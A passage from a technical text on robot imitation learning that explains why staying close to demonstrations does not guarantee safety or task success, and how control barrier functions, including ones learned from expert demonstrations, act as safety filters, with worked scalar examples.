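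Human demonstrators also rely on information that the current state does not contain. In one simulated task from the Libero collection, Lazzati and colleagues found that people paused at a drawer handle before pulling, perhaps to check their grip. If the pause lasts ten steps, a policy without memory is trained on ten examples of waiting and one of pulling in nearly the same state. If it reproduces those proportions, it waits ten steps on average, but it doesn't wait at all in about 9% of runs and waits more than 30 steps in about 5%.

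The stability theorems assume that the expert policy is a function of the current state. Across 90 Libero tasks, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did. If a demonstrator's action depends on how long they have waited, no function of the current state can describe it, and more data will not reduce the demonstration error to zero.

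### Staying close, staying safe and finishing the task

Even where every assumption holds, a bound on the imitation gap only keeps the robot near the demonstration. It does not guarantee that the robot will avoid forbidden states (safety) or finish the task (success). For example, a peg that stays within 2 millimetres of the demonstrated path can still miss a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. A robot can also be safe or successful without staying near a demonstration, since it may be safe standing still or may finish the task by a different route.

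Low error on the demonstrations does not ensure success either. In several Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found large differences in success between chunked and single-step policies that predicted held-out actions about equally well.

A control barrier function addresses safety directly. For dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, it is a smooth function h that is zero or positive on the states an engineer wants to certify as safe. At every state in a region around them, an allowed action must exist with

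∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The system may move towards the boundary of the safe set, but h cannot fall any further once it reaches zero. A sufficiently smooth policy that always satisfies this condition therefore never leaves the set. If the learned policy proposes an action that violates the condition, a filter can replace it with the nearest action that satisfies it.

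In the continuous-time example dx/dt = 0.2x + u, let the safe states be those with x ≤ 1, and choose h = 1 − x and α(h) = 2h. The condition becomes

u ≤ 2 − 2.2x.

The wrong-slope policy u = −0.1x meets this condition until x reaches about 0.95. The filter then overrides the policy, and the state settles at 1, whereas the expert would have brought it back to zero. The filter keeps the system safe but doesn't stop it from drifting away from the demonstration and failing at the task.

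### Learning a safety certificate from demonstrations

A barrier function can be hard to design by hand, because an engineer has to check that a suitable action exists throughout the region. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit one to recorded states and actions when the dynamics are known:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around every demonstrated state. Together, the balls form a region that has to lie inside the known safe area.
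2. Sample states from a thin layer around this region and treat them as unsafe. This requires no unsafe demonstrations.
3. Fit h so that it is positive on the demonstrated states and negative on the samples from the layer. The recorded actions must also satisfy the barrier condition.
4. Check that the data are dense enough, given how steeply h and the dynamics can change, to extend these properties to the states in between.

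For example, if h is at most −0.1 on the layer samples and its slope is at most 2, every state in the layer has to be less than 0.05 from a sample to guarantee that h is negative throughout the layer. The barrier condition needs a similar check around the demonstrated states, so this method also requires a lot of data when there are many state variables.

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions for a two-dimensional problem. They also learned barrier functions for two simulated drones that had to avoid each other, using demonstrations from an existing controller and from people playing through a video-game interface.

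The certified set lies inside the balls, so a filter based on it also keeps the system within ε of some demonstrated state. This limits distribution shift in a way that the hand-designed limit x ≤ 1 does not. But the nearest demonstrated state may belong to a different part of the task, so the robot could stop halfway or go backwards and still satisfy the certificate.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to imperfect measurements. The method requires models of the dynamics and of how measurements depend on the state, both with known error bounds. In the scalar example, if the measured state x̂ may be off by 0.05, an engineer can apply the condition to the worst case, x̂ + 0.05, which changes the limit on the action to u ≤ 1.89 − 2.2x̂. If the measurement is exact, the state then settles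 at 0.945 instead of 1, so allowing for the error reduces the usable space.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with colour camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a real road, the error bound would also have to cover glare, rain and hidden vehicles. If the bound were too small, the certificate could be wrong. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) continue this work.

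### When the demonstration is wrong

Stability can make a learned policy repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose that x must stay below 1, but the demonstrator overshoots to 1.05 on the way to the goal. A learned policy with an imitation gap of at most 0.02 peaks between 1.03 and 1.07, so every run breaks the limit, whereas a less accurate policy might sometimes stay below it. If the learned policy also contracts towards the demonstrated path, runs that start elsewhere converge to the same overshoot.

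A filter with the correct limit would prevent the overshoot by making the robot depart from the demonstration by at least 0.05, so here the robot cannot both stay safe and copy the demonstration exactly.

A barrier function learned from the same demonstration might not help. Robey and colleagues require every demonstrated state to lie inside a safe area that the engineer specifies, so a correct specification would exclude the overshoot. If the engineer does not know about the limit and places balls of radius 0.1 around the demonstrated states, the region they cover extends to 1.15. The fitted function could then certify the overshoot as safe, and the filter would let the robot repeat it.
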